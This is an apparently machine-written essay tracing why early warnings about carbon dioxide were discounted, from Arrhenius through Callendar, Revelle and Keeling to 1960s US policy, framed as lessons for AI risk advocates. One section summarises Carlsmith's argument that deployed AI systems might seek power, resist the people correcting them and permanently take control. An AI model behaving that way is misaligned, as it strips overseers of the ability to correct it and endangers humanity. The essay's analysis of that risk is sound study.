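# Why early warnings about carbon dioxide were discounted, and what AI risk advocates can learn

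## The question, the science and the terms

Carbon dioxide is a gas that enters the air when people burn coal, oil and natural gas, and it slows the escape of the Earth's heat to space. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount of the gas in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C, and his physical idea was correct. In 1983 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the subject and recommended more research, but no move away from fossil fuel. Hardly anyone had worked on the problem for much of the time between. The historian Spencer Weart wrote in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997) that scientists learned "almost nothing of value" about global warming for more than half a century after Arrhenius, and began to take it seriously only in the late 1950s.

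The delay is relevant to AI risk advocates. These are people and groups who argue that highly capable AI systems could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, including loss of human control over them, and that this possibility (advanced AI risk) calls for action now. Like the climate scientists, they want governments to act before the harm is obvious.

Eighty-seven years overstates how long warnings were discounted, though, because Arrhenius was not warning anyone. According to the American Institute of Physics essay *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2024), he expected carbon dioxide to take about three thousand years to double and saw no problem in the increase. An early warning is a public or official statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made before the harm is plainly visible. By that standard, warnings about carbon dioxide began in the 1950s, when the physicist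 Gilbert Plass wrote that warming could be "a serious problem to future generations". That makes the delay in acting on warnings closer to thirty years than ninety. A separate question is why so few people tested Arrhenius's published calculation in the sixty years before Plass.

### How carbon dioxide warms the surface

Sunlight passes through clear air and warms the ground, which gives off that heat as infrared radiation. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let this radiation through, but water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb it, even in trace amounts.

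AIP's *Simple Models of Climate Change* (2025) describes what happens next, layer by layer. Each layer of air absorbs some of the radiation coming from below, then radiates some of the energy upward and some back down. Air gets thinner and colder with height, and eventually the radiation reaches a layer thin enough to let it out to space. Extra carbon dioxide makes that layer absorb more, so the heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet therefore takes in more energy than it gives off, and everything below warms until the outflow matches the sunlight again. John Tyndall, who measured the absorption in his laboratory in 1859, compared the atmosphere to a dam that deepens the stream behind it.

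The layers are easy to miss. Anyone who pictures the atmosphere as one pane of glass will conclude that more gas makes no difference once the pane absorbs all the heat it can. This saturation objection dominated from 1900 to the 1950s. *Infrared radiation and planetary temperature* (Pierrehumbert, 2011) answers it with the example of Venus. The Venusian atmosphere as a whole is saturated, yet more carbon dioxide would make the planet hotter still, because heat leaves only from the thin upper air.

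Water vapour amplifies the warming from carbon dioxide, because it is also a greenhouse gas and warmer air holds more of it. Pierrehumbert notes that without any carbon dioxide, much of the vapour would rain out and the Earth would freeze over.

### Climate sensitivity

Carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly in one band of the infrared. The centre of the band is already nearly opaque, so additional gas does its work at the edges, and each added tonne counts for slightly less than the one before. The result is a logarithmic rule: going from 280 to 560 parts per million (ppm) gives the same push as going from 560 to 1,120. Scientists therefore state the strength of the effect per doubling. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and for any other increase

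eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(new concentration ÷ old concentration).

The concentration in 2026 is 54% above its pre-industrial level, and log₂(1.54) is about 0.62. With a sensitivity of 3°C, that much carbon dioxide would eventually warm the surface by 1.9°C. It would eventually warm the surface by 1.2°C with a sensitivity of 2°C, and by 3.1°C with a sensitivity of 5°C.

Those three values are based on published research. *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*, from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 3°C. The IPCC's very likely range is 2 to 5°C. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) uses warm and cold periods of the distant past to reach an estimate of 2.8°C, with a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 2.4 and 3.4°C. Recent reconstructions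 of the Pliocene, a warm epoch that ended 2.6 million years ago, had pointed to 4.8°C. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in ice sheets, land surface and vegetation had amplified the ancient warming in a way that modern emissions would not. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes an active debate and cites an argument for 4.5°C.

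Climate sensitivity is hard to pin down because it is a quotient. Cooper and colleagues write it as the extra energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, divided by the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms. If a doubling traps roughly 4 watts per square metre and the planet sheds 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. If the planet sheds 0.4 watts less per degree, the sensitivity rises to 4.4°C, but if it sheds 0.4 watts more, the sensitivity falls only to 2.4°C. The divisor is uncertain mainly because of clouds. Pierrehumbert calls the basic radiative physics "unassailable", the amplification by water vapour fairly well known, and the response of clouds less so. There is still no exact figure for sensitivity, so anyone who decided in 1983 to wait for one would still be waiting.

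### Why levelling off is not enough

Carbon dioxide causes a stock harm, meaning that the damage depends on the accumulated total, so it continues after yearly emissions stop growing. Sterman's *Risk Communication on Climate* uses a bathtub to explain this because the comparison requires no calculus. The water is the carbon dioxide in the air, the tap is the year's emissions, and the drain is what oceans and plants absorb.

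The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, estimates that about 56% of each year's emissions over the past six decades has been removed from the air. At that rate, about 24 billion tonnes of the 2026 emissions would be removed and 19 billion would stay. Each 7.8 billion tonnes or so that stays raises the concentration by 1 ppm, so the yearly rise would be about 2.4 ppm. The table projects the concentration over twenty years, starting from 427.7 ppm and keeping removal fixed at 24 billion tonnes a year.

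| Yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | Left in the air each year (billion tonnes) | Concentration after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 43, held level | 19 | 476 ppm |
| 32, a quarter lower | 8 | 448 ppm |
| 24, 44% lower | 0 | 428 ppm |

Treating the drain as fixed is a simplification, and it makes the bottom row too optimistic. Oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide because its level in the air has been rising. If the level stopped rising, they would absorb less over time, and emissions would have to keep falling towards zero to hold it steady.

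The top row is close to what has happened. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over 2016–25, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Fossil emissions may fall by 0.4% in 2026, though the projection ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia push total emissions to a record anyway. The carbon dioxide concentration rose from 410 ppm in 2019 to 425.7 ppm in the Global Carbon Project figures for 2025, and then to 427.7 ppm in 2026. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that the yearly peak on Mauna Loa in Hawaii reached 432.0 ppm in May, up 1.8 ppm in twelve months.

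A government that waits for visible damage before it cuts carbon dioxide emissions will get that damage, plus the effects of the gas that builds up while it makes the cuts. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, the result is practically irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it at acceptable cost within a human lifetime.

### The argument about advanced AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the core argument in six steps, each conditional on the ones before: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks which confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans using a realistic picture of the world; (2) developers have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to make than systems that merely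 look good enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power, since power helps with almost any objective; (5) this grows until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) the loss amounts to a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021, raised it to more than 10% in 2022, and called the estimate highly unstable. Small changes to the probability of each step change the result a lot. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 60% to less than 5%. The main doubt is about the middle steps. People decide how to train and deploy AI systems, whereas chimpanzees, as Carlsmith concedes, did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People may also find and correct bad objectives while the stakes are small. There is also no laboratory measurement, like Tyndall's with his tube of gas, from which the danger can be calculated. Carlsmith worries that, unlike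 spilled nuclear waste, a capable system with bad objectives would work against the people correcting it.

### Three ways to discount a warning

A warning is discounted when it receives less weight than the evidence of its time deserves. It may go unnoticed by the people who could use it. Scientific findings can go unnoticed too. Eunice Newton Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, discovered that carbon dioxide absorbs heat three years before Tyndall did, and AIP records that the scientific community ignored her brief note. Explaining a case like Foote's requires looking at journals, professional circles and the author's standing.

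Readers may instead understand a warning and judge it wrong. Most meteorologists disbelieved Guy Stewart Callendar, the English engineer who argued in 1938 that warming had begun. An explanation of their disbelief has to start with what they knew of the evidence, what proof they demanded, and whether they would have demanded as much from a fellow meteorologist.

A shelved warning has been noticed and accepted as plausible, but those in charge do nothing beyond ordering more study, as in 1983. Costs, incentives and electoral calendars may explain this, as may a considered judgement that waiting would do little harm. More publicity, which would help an unnoticed warning, does little for a shelved one because those in charge have already read it.

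### Proposed causes of delay

Uncertain timing is the most obvious possible reason the warnings were discounted. Among people who expected warming, estimates of how long it would take differed by a factor of about thirty. Arrhenius estimated three thousand years, while the Russian climate expert Mikhail Budyko, according to AIP, said in 1962 that it would come in the "next century or so". When a harm has no date, an official can use the same reason every year to postpone acting on it.

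Diffuse benefits are gains from prevention that are spread thinly over many people, countries and later generations, while the costs fall on identifiable groups now. Suppose a limit on coal costs ten companies $100 million each, or $1 billion in total, and prevents $4 billion in damage worldwide. Each company has a strong reason to fight the limit, while the benefit divided among eight billion people is only 50 cents each, and some of those people are not yet born.

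Disciplinary gatekeeping means judging a claim by whether its author belongs to the field that supposedly has authority on the question. Callendar was an expert on steam, and the people who judged his claim were meteorologists. But a field's doubts can be sound, so gatekeeping counts as a cause only where a claim was discounted because of its author's field rather than its quality.

These causes cannot all explain the same episode. Nobody asked coal companies to pay for anything in 1938, so diffuse benefits cannot explain the doubts about Callendar. Gatekeeping does not explain 1983 well, because the Academy was the gatekeeper and already accepted that warming was likely. Uncertain timing could have been a cause in both years. Other possible causes include company campaigns and rivalry between countries.

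### Hindsight and the reasonable doubter

Hindsight selection is the error of studying warnings that came true while overlooking similar ones that did not. If a hundred warnings have equally good evidence and ten come true, a historian who reads only about those ten will find the doubters wrong every time, even though someone who doubted all hundred would have been right nine times in ten. Climate science produced its own warning that did not come true. Around 1970 some scientists argued that smoke and sulphate particles would cool the planet, and Northern Hemisphere temperatures had in fact fallen since the 1940s. Nobody yet knows whether the warnings about AI will come true. Advocates can learn from the climate record how a true warning comes to be discounted, but that record is not evidence that a different warning is true.

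Some past doubters were reasonable. AIP judges that the scientists who brushed Callendar aside "were reasoning well enough". The warming before 1940 was mostly natural, as they suspected, and they could not tell from the physics of the day whether more carbon dioxide would matter much. AIP also says Callendar had sound reasons to reopen the question. On that reading, the evidence of 1938 was strong enough to justify a research programme, which it did not get, but not limits on coal.

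### What each kind of evidence can show

Published papers show what scientists argued and when, but not who read them or what readers privately thought. Government and company files fill part of that gap because they record the reasons people gave one another at the time. These files survive unevenly, and some become public only through lawsuits or campaigns. Comparing old forecasts with later measurements shows whether a warning was accurate, but not whether a reader in 1975 had grounds to trust it. Studying other hazards helps with hindsight selection, provided the sample includes false alarms, meaning warnings that led to costly action against a harm that was not real.

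Economic theory can show when waiting is the better choice, but not why a particular official waited. Experiments can isolate a single cause, but their subjects are usually volunteers with nothing at stake. Surveys measure what the public and experts believe about AI today. Expert agreement is useful but can be wrong. In 1951, for example, the American Meteorological Society's standard compendium treated the carbon dioxide theory of climate as abandoned.

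## What scientists published about carbon dioxide, and how colleagues answered, 1896 to 1960

### Arrhenius and the ice ages

Arrhenius wanted to explain why ice had once covered northern Europe. Members of the Stockholm Physics Society had been arguing about the ice ages, and he wrote in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896) that he would not otherwise have undertaken "these tedious calculations".

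Arrhenius calculated the ground temperature at which the heat reaching a place equals the heat leaving it, for ten-degree bands of latitude, in each of four seasons, at six levels of carbon dioxide. He estimated how much infrared radiation the air absorbs from the American physicist Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the full moon. Moonlight passes through more air when the moon is low, so comparing measurements of a low moon and a high one shows how much heat the air absorbs. The calculations took up to a year, according to Anderson, Hawkins and Jones (2016) in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*. Arrhenius let water vapour increase as the air warmed, but he kept clouds, winds and ocean currents constant.

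Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the ground by about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north. He also noticed that temperature rose with the logarithm of the amount of gas. In his calculations, increasing carbon dioxide by half caused about 3.4°C of warming, and increasing the new amount by half again caused about another 3.4°C. An ice age would require carbon dioxide to fall to 55 to 62% of its 1896 level, which would cool the ground by 4 to 5°C.

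This could explain the ice ages only if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air had varied that much. Arrhenius relied on a colleague, the geologist Arvid Högbom, who had listed everything that adds the gas to the air or removes it, including the burning of coal. The world mined about 500 million tons of coal a year, enough to add roughly a thousandth of what the air already held each year. This interested Högbom because the weathering of rocks removes carbon dioxide at a similar rate. At that pace, doubling the amount in the air would take a thousand years even if all the added gas stayed there, and both men expected seawater to absorb five-sixths of it.

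Robert Rohde points out in a note to a facsimile edition that Arrhenius's paper does not state outright that burning coal will warm the Earth. Arrhenius did say so in a lecture the year the paper came out, and he welcomed the idea, because later generations would "live under a warmer sky". Others were even keener. In 1901 the Swedish meteorologist Nils Ekholm, quoted by Anderson and colleagues, hoped that people would learn to regulate the climate and prevent the next ice age. The chemist Walther Nernst imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the planet. By 1908 coal burning had grown enough for Arrhenius to suggest that warming might appear within a few centuries, but he still mentioned it only in passing.

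So when scientists rejected his calculation in the following years, they were rejecting one of several explanations of the ice ages, not a warning, and they had little reason to check carefully whether they were right. This became a problem later, because by the time anyone wanted to warn about carbon dioxide, meteorologists had long believed that somebody had already disproved the theory.

### The saturation objection

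Knut Ångström, another Swedish physicist, published the supposed disproof in 1900. His assistant, J. Koch, had sent infrared radiation through a tube containing somewhat less carbon dioxide than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. When Koch cut the amount of gas by a third, the amount of radiation that passed through hardly changed.

The objection has four steps: (1) carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation only in certain bands of wavelengths; (2) in those bands, the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs nearly all it can; (3) water vapour, which is far more plentiful, absorbs in the same bands; (4) therefore, more carbon dioxide cannot trap more heat.

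Koch's measurement, which supported step 2, was less precise than he thought. Spencer Weart, who wrote the AIP history, notes that Koch reported a change in absorption of no more than 0.4%, while a modern calculation gives about 1%. Step 3 was based on readings from crude spectrographs, which blurred fine detail into broad bands and made the two gases appear to overlap completely. The worst mistake was inferring step 4, which would not follow even if the first three steps were true.

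A simple calculation shows why, using a planet that absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, roughly the Earth's figure, and has a one-layer atmosphere that absorbs all the infrared radiation from the ground. The planet's temperature is steady only if 240 watts leave the top of the layer. The layer radiates equally up and down, so it also sends 240 watts down. The ground then receives 480 watts, half from the Sun and half from the air, and warms until it gives off 480.

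If a second, equally opaque layer is added on top, it sends 240 watts to space and 240 watts down, so it needs 480 watts from the lower layer. The lower layer must therefore also send 480 watts down, and the ground receives 720. Because radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the ground settles at about 30°C under one layer and 62°C under two. Real ground is cooler because rising air also carries heat away from it. In both cases, none of the ground's radiation reaches space directly, so a test like Koch's would have found both atmospheres saturated even though the ground is 32°C hotter under two layers.

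Arrhenius answered Ångström with a long paper that scathingly attacked Koch's measurement. He argued, correctly, that the absorption that mattered was in the upper layers of the atmosphere, that those layers contained very little water vapour, and that the absorption bands of water vapour and carbon dioxide did not entirely overlap. Other scientists seem not to have noticed the paper, or not to have understood its complicated arguments. Even the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin, one of the few who had worked on carbon dioxide and climate, concluded that Ångström had won and turned to other questions.

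E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, published the next good calculation in 1931. He found that doubling or halving carbon dioxide would change the surface temperature by about 4°C, and he allowed for the heat that rising air carries, which Arrhenius had not done. He also explained that the error had lasted because physicists were interested in what absorption bands revealed about quantum mechanics "and not in getting accurate absorption coefficients". Hardly anyone noticed this paper either. Hulburt was little known, and he published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read.

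Nobody refuted Arrhenius's reply or Hulburt's calculation. They went unnoticed because Arrhenius's argument was hard to follow, Hulburt published in an unsuitable journal, and the few scientists in the field saw no urgency in a question about the distant future. Meanwhile, the objection that water vapour masks the effect of carbon dioxide became official doctrine, and a US Weather Bureau publication called this masking a "fatal blow" to the theory.

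### Oceans, plants and the balance of nature

Even a scientist who saw that the saturation objection was wrong had reasons not to worry. The oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, so it seemed natural that they would absorb nearly all the carbon dioxide people added. Extra carbon dioxide also makes plants grow faster, and they store carbon as they grow. Rough calculations appeared to confirm that living things could absorb any surplus. In 1948 one respected expert wrote that the carbon cycle's self-regulating mechanisms "can cope with the present influx".

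These arguments rested on a nearly universal belief in a balance of nature, in which the Earth corrects any disturbance by itself. Scientists had not tested this belief, but it agreed with what they could observe, because no one had yet shown that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air was changing. The slow pace of fuel burning also reassured them. A well-known estimate from 1924 was that carbon dioxide in the air would take 500 years to double, even if the oceans absorbed none of it.

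The ocean argument is weak because it relies on how much carbon dioxide the ocean can hold rather than how fast the ocean absorbs it. Only the surface water touches the air, and once it has absorbed its share, further uptake depends on deep water rising to replace it. The oceans could keep up with industrial emissions if this exchange took a few years but not if it took thousands, and before the 1950s nobody knew how long it took.

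### Callendar's case in 1938

Callendar, the steam engineer, presented a paper to Britain's Royal Meteorological Society in February 1938. *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) describes it as three papers in one, because it argues separately that carbon dioxide is rising, that the rise should warm the surface, and that the surface is warming.

For the first claim, Callendar collected old measurements of carbon dioxide, kept those he thought came from clean air, and found a rise of 6% between 1880 and 1935. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, also estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tonnes of the gas in half a century and that three-quarters had stayed in the air. At 7.8 billion tonnes to each part per million, that is about 14 ppm, or a rise of roughly 5%, which nearly matches the 6% he found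 from a different set of records.

He calculated the warming by dividing the air into layers, each with its own temperature, water vapour and carbon dioxide. He worked out how much more heat the layers would send down to the ground as carbon dioxide increased, and arrived at 2°C for a doubling. This method answered the saturation objection directly, because it did not treat the atmosphere as a single slab.

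Callendar compiled temperature readings from 147 weather stations, mostly by hand from volumes published by the Smithsonian Institution, and adjusted for the stations' uneven spread around the world. He found that the land had warmed by about 0.3°C since 1880. To check whether growing towns had distorted the figures, he compared city stations with rural ones and found no effect, although his samples were small. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared his series with a modern one built from as many as 2,000 stations and found close agreement.

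Callendar then compared the warming his theory predicted, 0.03°C per decade, with the 0.06°C that thermometers had recorded. He concluded that carbon dioxide explained about half of the warming.

Callendar did not think this was bad news. He wrote that burning fossil fuel would help crops at the northern edge of cultivation and that "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely". By the definition used here, neither he nor Arrhenius was giving an early warning. But later warnings depended on Callendar's factual claim, so its reception matters.

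### What the meteorologists objected to

The Society's journal printed the discussion along with the paper. The speakers questioned the radiation physics and the old carbon dioxide measurements, and one asked Callendar to say more about how carbon moves between air, land and sea. Callendar replied that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the paper and that he had no room for them. Archer and Pierrehumbert consider his treatment of carbon exchange the thinnest part of his case and think he should have cut something else. The objections meteorologists made at the meeting and in later years vary a good deal in quality.

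| Objection | Kind | What later work found |
|---|---|---|
| Old carbon dioxide measurements are unreliable | Sound | Many were, though ice cores support the ones Callendar selected |
| The warming may be natural | Sound | Most of the warming before 1940 was |
| The calculation leaves out rising air and changes in cloud | Sound | Both matter, and the effect of clouds is still uncertain |
| Water vapour already absorbs the same radiation | Mistaken | The gases absorb at different wavelengths within each band, and the upper air is dry |
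| The oceans will take up the extra gas | Mistaken | The surface water returns most of it to the air |
| People are too small a force to change the climate | Mistaken | They have changed it |
| The author is not a meteorologist | Social | It has no bearing on whether the claim is true |

The social objection came from Sir George Simpson, an eminent meteorologist who soon afterwards became head of the Society. Simpson called the match between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence", Perkowitz (2021) reports in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate*. Simpson also thought that someone from outside the field was bound to misjudge the effect of moving air on how much radiation is absorbed.

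Simpson's remark is the clearest sign of disciplinary gatekeeping in the episode, but it also contains a fair technical point. Callendar had left out the heat that rising air carries up from the ground, and someone who studied atmospheric circulation would have quickly noticed the omission. Simpson could have made this criticism without mentioning Callendar's profession, but he chose to mention it, so the sound objection is hard to separate from the snobbish one.

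Callendar was also less of an outsider than he is usually made out to be. Fleming (2007), in *The Callendar Effect*, records that he was a Fellow of the Society, served on its council and had many distinguished scientists as friends. His father was a famous physicist, and leading meteorologists praised his own papers on how gases absorb infrared radiation. The profession did not silence him, since the Society gave him a hearing and space in its journal, and he went on to publish about three dozen more papers.

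Gatekeeping is easier to see in the standards of proof. The meteorologists wanted Callendar to show that carbon dioxide mattered, with better data and a fuller account of the atmosphere than anyone then had, but they did not ask for comparable evidence that it did not matter. In *On Some Studies in Terrestrial Radiation*, Simpson (1929) had assumed that water vapour was the only gas in the air that absorbs and emits long-wave radiation. Such an assumption is normal in a first calculation, but it meant that Simpson, who later lectured Callendar on the absorption of radiation, had left carbon dioxide out of his own work.

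Hulburt's case suggests that a lack of credentials was not the main problem. He was a professional physicist and his calculation included rising air, yet he got less attention than Callendar. Most meteorologists thought the saturation objection had settled the matter, and they would probably have doubted anyone who reopened it.

### Were the doubters right?

Weart's view that the scientists who dismissed Callendar reasoned well enough is easiest to defend when it comes to the temperature record. Callendar insisted he could show that carbon dioxide had already warmed the climate, but he could not. Hawkins and Jones list carbon dioxide as only one of several likely causes of the early warming. The others include a natural fluctuation, recovery from large volcanic eruptions in the late nineteenth century and changes in the Sun. Archer and Pierrehumbert write that the human influence did not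 rise above natural variability until the 1970s. Simpson's "coincidence" was therefore closer to the truth about the years before 1940 than Callendar's explanation.

Overclaiming also weakened Callendar's case. He had tied his theory to a recent warming trend, which then stopped. Land temperatures fell slightly until about 1975, and Hawkins, in Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world* (2013), names this as one reason the doubts continued. A meteorologist who had accepted the theory in 1938 because the world was warming had a reason to drop it in 1955, even though the physics had not changed. An argument based mainly on the physics would have lost less support.

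Weart is too generous to the doubters on the saturation objection, though. Physicists at the time could not settle the size of the effect, but the claim that more carbon dioxide could make no difference was an error. Arrhenius had explained why soon after 1900, as had Hulburt in 1931 and Callendar in 1938, so a careful reader of the journals in 1940 could have known that the standard reason for expecting no warming was wrong.

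### What changed minds in the 1950s

The evidence that ended the saturation objection came from research outside climate science. After the Second World War, the US military funded research on almost anything that happened in the air or the sea, and weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels. New instruments showed that at the low pressures of the upper atmosphere, each absorption band separates into a cluster of narrow lines, which Weart compares to a picket fence with gaps that let radiation through. The lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour did not coincide. In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that more carbon dioxide in the upper air must change the balance of radiation.

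In 1956 Gilbert Plass, a physicist who made calculations for weapons engineers, extended the calculation down to the surface, wavelength by wavelength and layer by layer. He did this out of curiosity. Like Callendar, he was not a meteorologist, but he had good absorption data and a computer, which Callendar had lacked. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 to 4°C of warming, and that burning fuel at the rate of the 1950s would cause 1.1°C per century. Critics had accused Callendar of ignoring real-world physics, and Plass similarly ignored changes in clouds and water vapour. One authority said his figures would need "many strong revisions". Yet Plass convinced people that spectroscopy gave no reason to dismiss the greenhouse effect.

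Scientists also didn't know how quickly the oceans would absorb added carbon dioxide. Plass thought it would stay in the air for a thousand years, while equally plausible estimates had the surface water absorbing it within days. They could investigate this with carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays produce in the air. It decays over thousands of years, so coal and oil are too old to contain any, and burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air with ordinary carbon. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess detected this dilution in the wood of recent trees. It was barely 1%, so he concluded that the oceans were absorbing most of the carbon from fuel. Later, better measurements showed much greater dilution.

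Suess then worked with Roger Revelle, an oceanographer at the Scripps Institution in California. They found that a typical molecule of carbon dioxide passes from the air into the sea within about ten years. This seemed to support the objection that the ocean would absorb the extra gas, until Revelle considered the chemistry of seawater. Dissolved carbon dioxide makes the water more acidic, and the acidity drives some of the gas back out. As a result, when carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, the carbon in the surface water rises by only about 1%, a tenth of what a simple calculation suggests. Molecules enter the sea quickly, but others leave it almost as quickly, so the total in the air stays high until the ocean's slow circulation carries carbon into the depths.

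Revelle did not see at first how much this mattered. He assumed that industry would go on emitting at a constant rate, and so predicted that carbon dioxide would level off after a few centuries at no more than 40% above its starting point. His explanation was also hard to follow. Callendar, who had more reason than anyone to welcome it, read the paper and wrote in 1958 that he still did not understand why the oceans were taking up so little. The finding could have been overlooked, as Arrhenius's reply to Ångström was, if two Swedish meteorologists, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, had not restated it clearly in 1959. Unlike Revelle, they assumed that industry would keep growing, and they forecast a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000.

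Critics could still complain, as they had before, that nobody had reliably measured an increase in carbon dioxide. A Scandinavian group set up 15 stations in the 1950s and got readings that differed by as much as a factor of two. Much of the variation came from faulty methods, but no one knew that yet. A leading authority called it "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates from measurements in limited areas, and most scientists thought more precise measurements would be a waste of money.

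Charles David Keeling, who had been measuring carbon dioxide in California, disagreed. He believed he could track down the sources of error one by one. New infrared instruments were about ten times as precise as earlier methods, if used with great care and far from cities and forests. Revelle and Suess happened to have enough money to hire him. Revelle wanted only a single set of measurements from around the world, which could be repeated twenty years later to see whether the average had changed. Keeling set up continuous measurements in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, and in 1960, with two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that the level was already rising. The rate was about what would be expected if most of the emissions were staying in the air.

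The Antarctic station soon ran out of funding and closed, but Keeling kept Mauna Loa going with one short interruption. If the Antarctic money had ended a year or two earlier, he would have had a baseline to report in 1960 but no rise. His answer to one of the main objections to Callendar depended on spare funds and on his conviction that his colleagues were wrong about what could be measured.

By then Revelle was telling journalists and government officials that greenhouse warming deserved serious attention. He could say that carbon dioxide was rising, that the oceans would not remove it quickly, and that more of it would trap more heat. But nobody could yet calculate what clouds would do, so he could not say how much the Earth would warm.

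### What the printed record leaves out

In October 1958 the British meteorologist Gordon Manley wrote to his friend Callendar that "CO2 has begun to come home, hasn't it?" All Our Yesterdays' *October 8, 1958* (2024) quotes the letter. A historian who had only the scientific journals would not know when someone like Manley accepted the idea, or whether he had ever doubted it much. In 1960 Callendar listed reasons why leading climate scientists disliked his idea, and according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* (2024) the last one was "They did not think of it themselves!" He may have been right, but this kind of resentment does not appear in printed discussions. Callendar left few letters and no personal journals, so even his own views are poorly documented.

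Nautilus also reports that scientists hardly cited Callendar's 1938 paper during his lifetime. But climatology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned his work briefly, so low citation counts do not prove that his colleagues had never heard of him. The lack of response to Hulburt's paper probably does mean that few meteorologists saw it. Arrhenius's reply to Ångström could have been ignored because people never opened it or because they gave up halfway through. An author whose paper goes unseen needs a different journal, while one whose readers give up needs a clearer explanation, which Bolin and Eriksson supplied for Revelle.

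## What governments were told and why they waited, 1965 to 1983

### The 1965 panel and its remedy

In November 1965 the White House published the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a survey of pollutants ranging from sewage to pesticides. Five scientists led by Roger Revelle wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. One of them was Keeling, whose measurements by then showed that atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen 1.36% in five years.

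The panel expected carbon dioxide to be about 25% above its nineteenth-century level by 2000, and calculated that this could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C. The range was so wide because the panel calculated the low figure with a constant amount of water vapour in the air, and the high figure with vapour increasing as the air warmed. Doubling carbon dioxide would have about three times the effect, so the same method gives roughly 2 to 12°C. The panel thought these figures were probably too high because its calculation, like Callendar's, left out the heat that rising air carries.

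Revelle and his colleagues wrote that they could not yet make "a useful prediction" of how the climate would change, but that computer models might make one possible in two or three years. They reported that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, when more than 40% of the increase in carbon dioxide from fuel occurred. They concluded that natural variation was at least partly hiding any warming.

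Revelle's panel recommended more measurements and suggested that, if the changes proved harmful, people could make the Earth reflect more sunlight by spreading small floating particles on the sea. At about $100 per square mile, a 1% change in reflectivity might cost $500 million a year, which the panel did not consider excessive. The panel forecast fuel use but did not propose burning less fuel. Elsewhere in the same report, as Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes, the committee suggested special taxes on polluters, but Revelle's panel did not apply the idea to carbon dioxide.

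In his covering statement, President Lyndon Johnson asked government departments to consider the recommendations and report back, but he did not mention carbon dioxide. The panel had not recommended cutting emissions. If Johnson had followed every recommendation in the appendix, he would have funded measurements, models and research on reflecting sunlight, but the country would have burned as much coal as before.

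### Moynihan, Heffner and a monitoring network that nobody built

Four years later, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist who advised President Richard Nixon on urban affairs, raised the subject in a memo to Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman. Moynihan (1969) wrote that the expected 25% rise in carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 7°F (3.9°C) and raise the sea by ten feet, which he suggested would mean losing New York and Washington.

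The seven degrees in Moynihan's memo was the top of the 1965 range, which started at 1.1°F. Revelle's panel had thought that range too high. The panel had also calculated that the Antarctic ice would take between 400 and 4,000 years to melt, depending on how much extra heat reached it, but Moynihan gave no date for his ten feet of sea level rise. He attached the panel's conclusions, which contain no temperature figures, so Ehrlichman could not have learned from them that the memo gave only the worst case.

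Moynihan mentioned burning less fuel in a parenthesis, as an example of the "fairly mammoth" efforts that might offset the rise in carbon dioxide. But he asked only that the administration get involved, and suggested starting with a worldwide monitoring system, perhaps through NATO.

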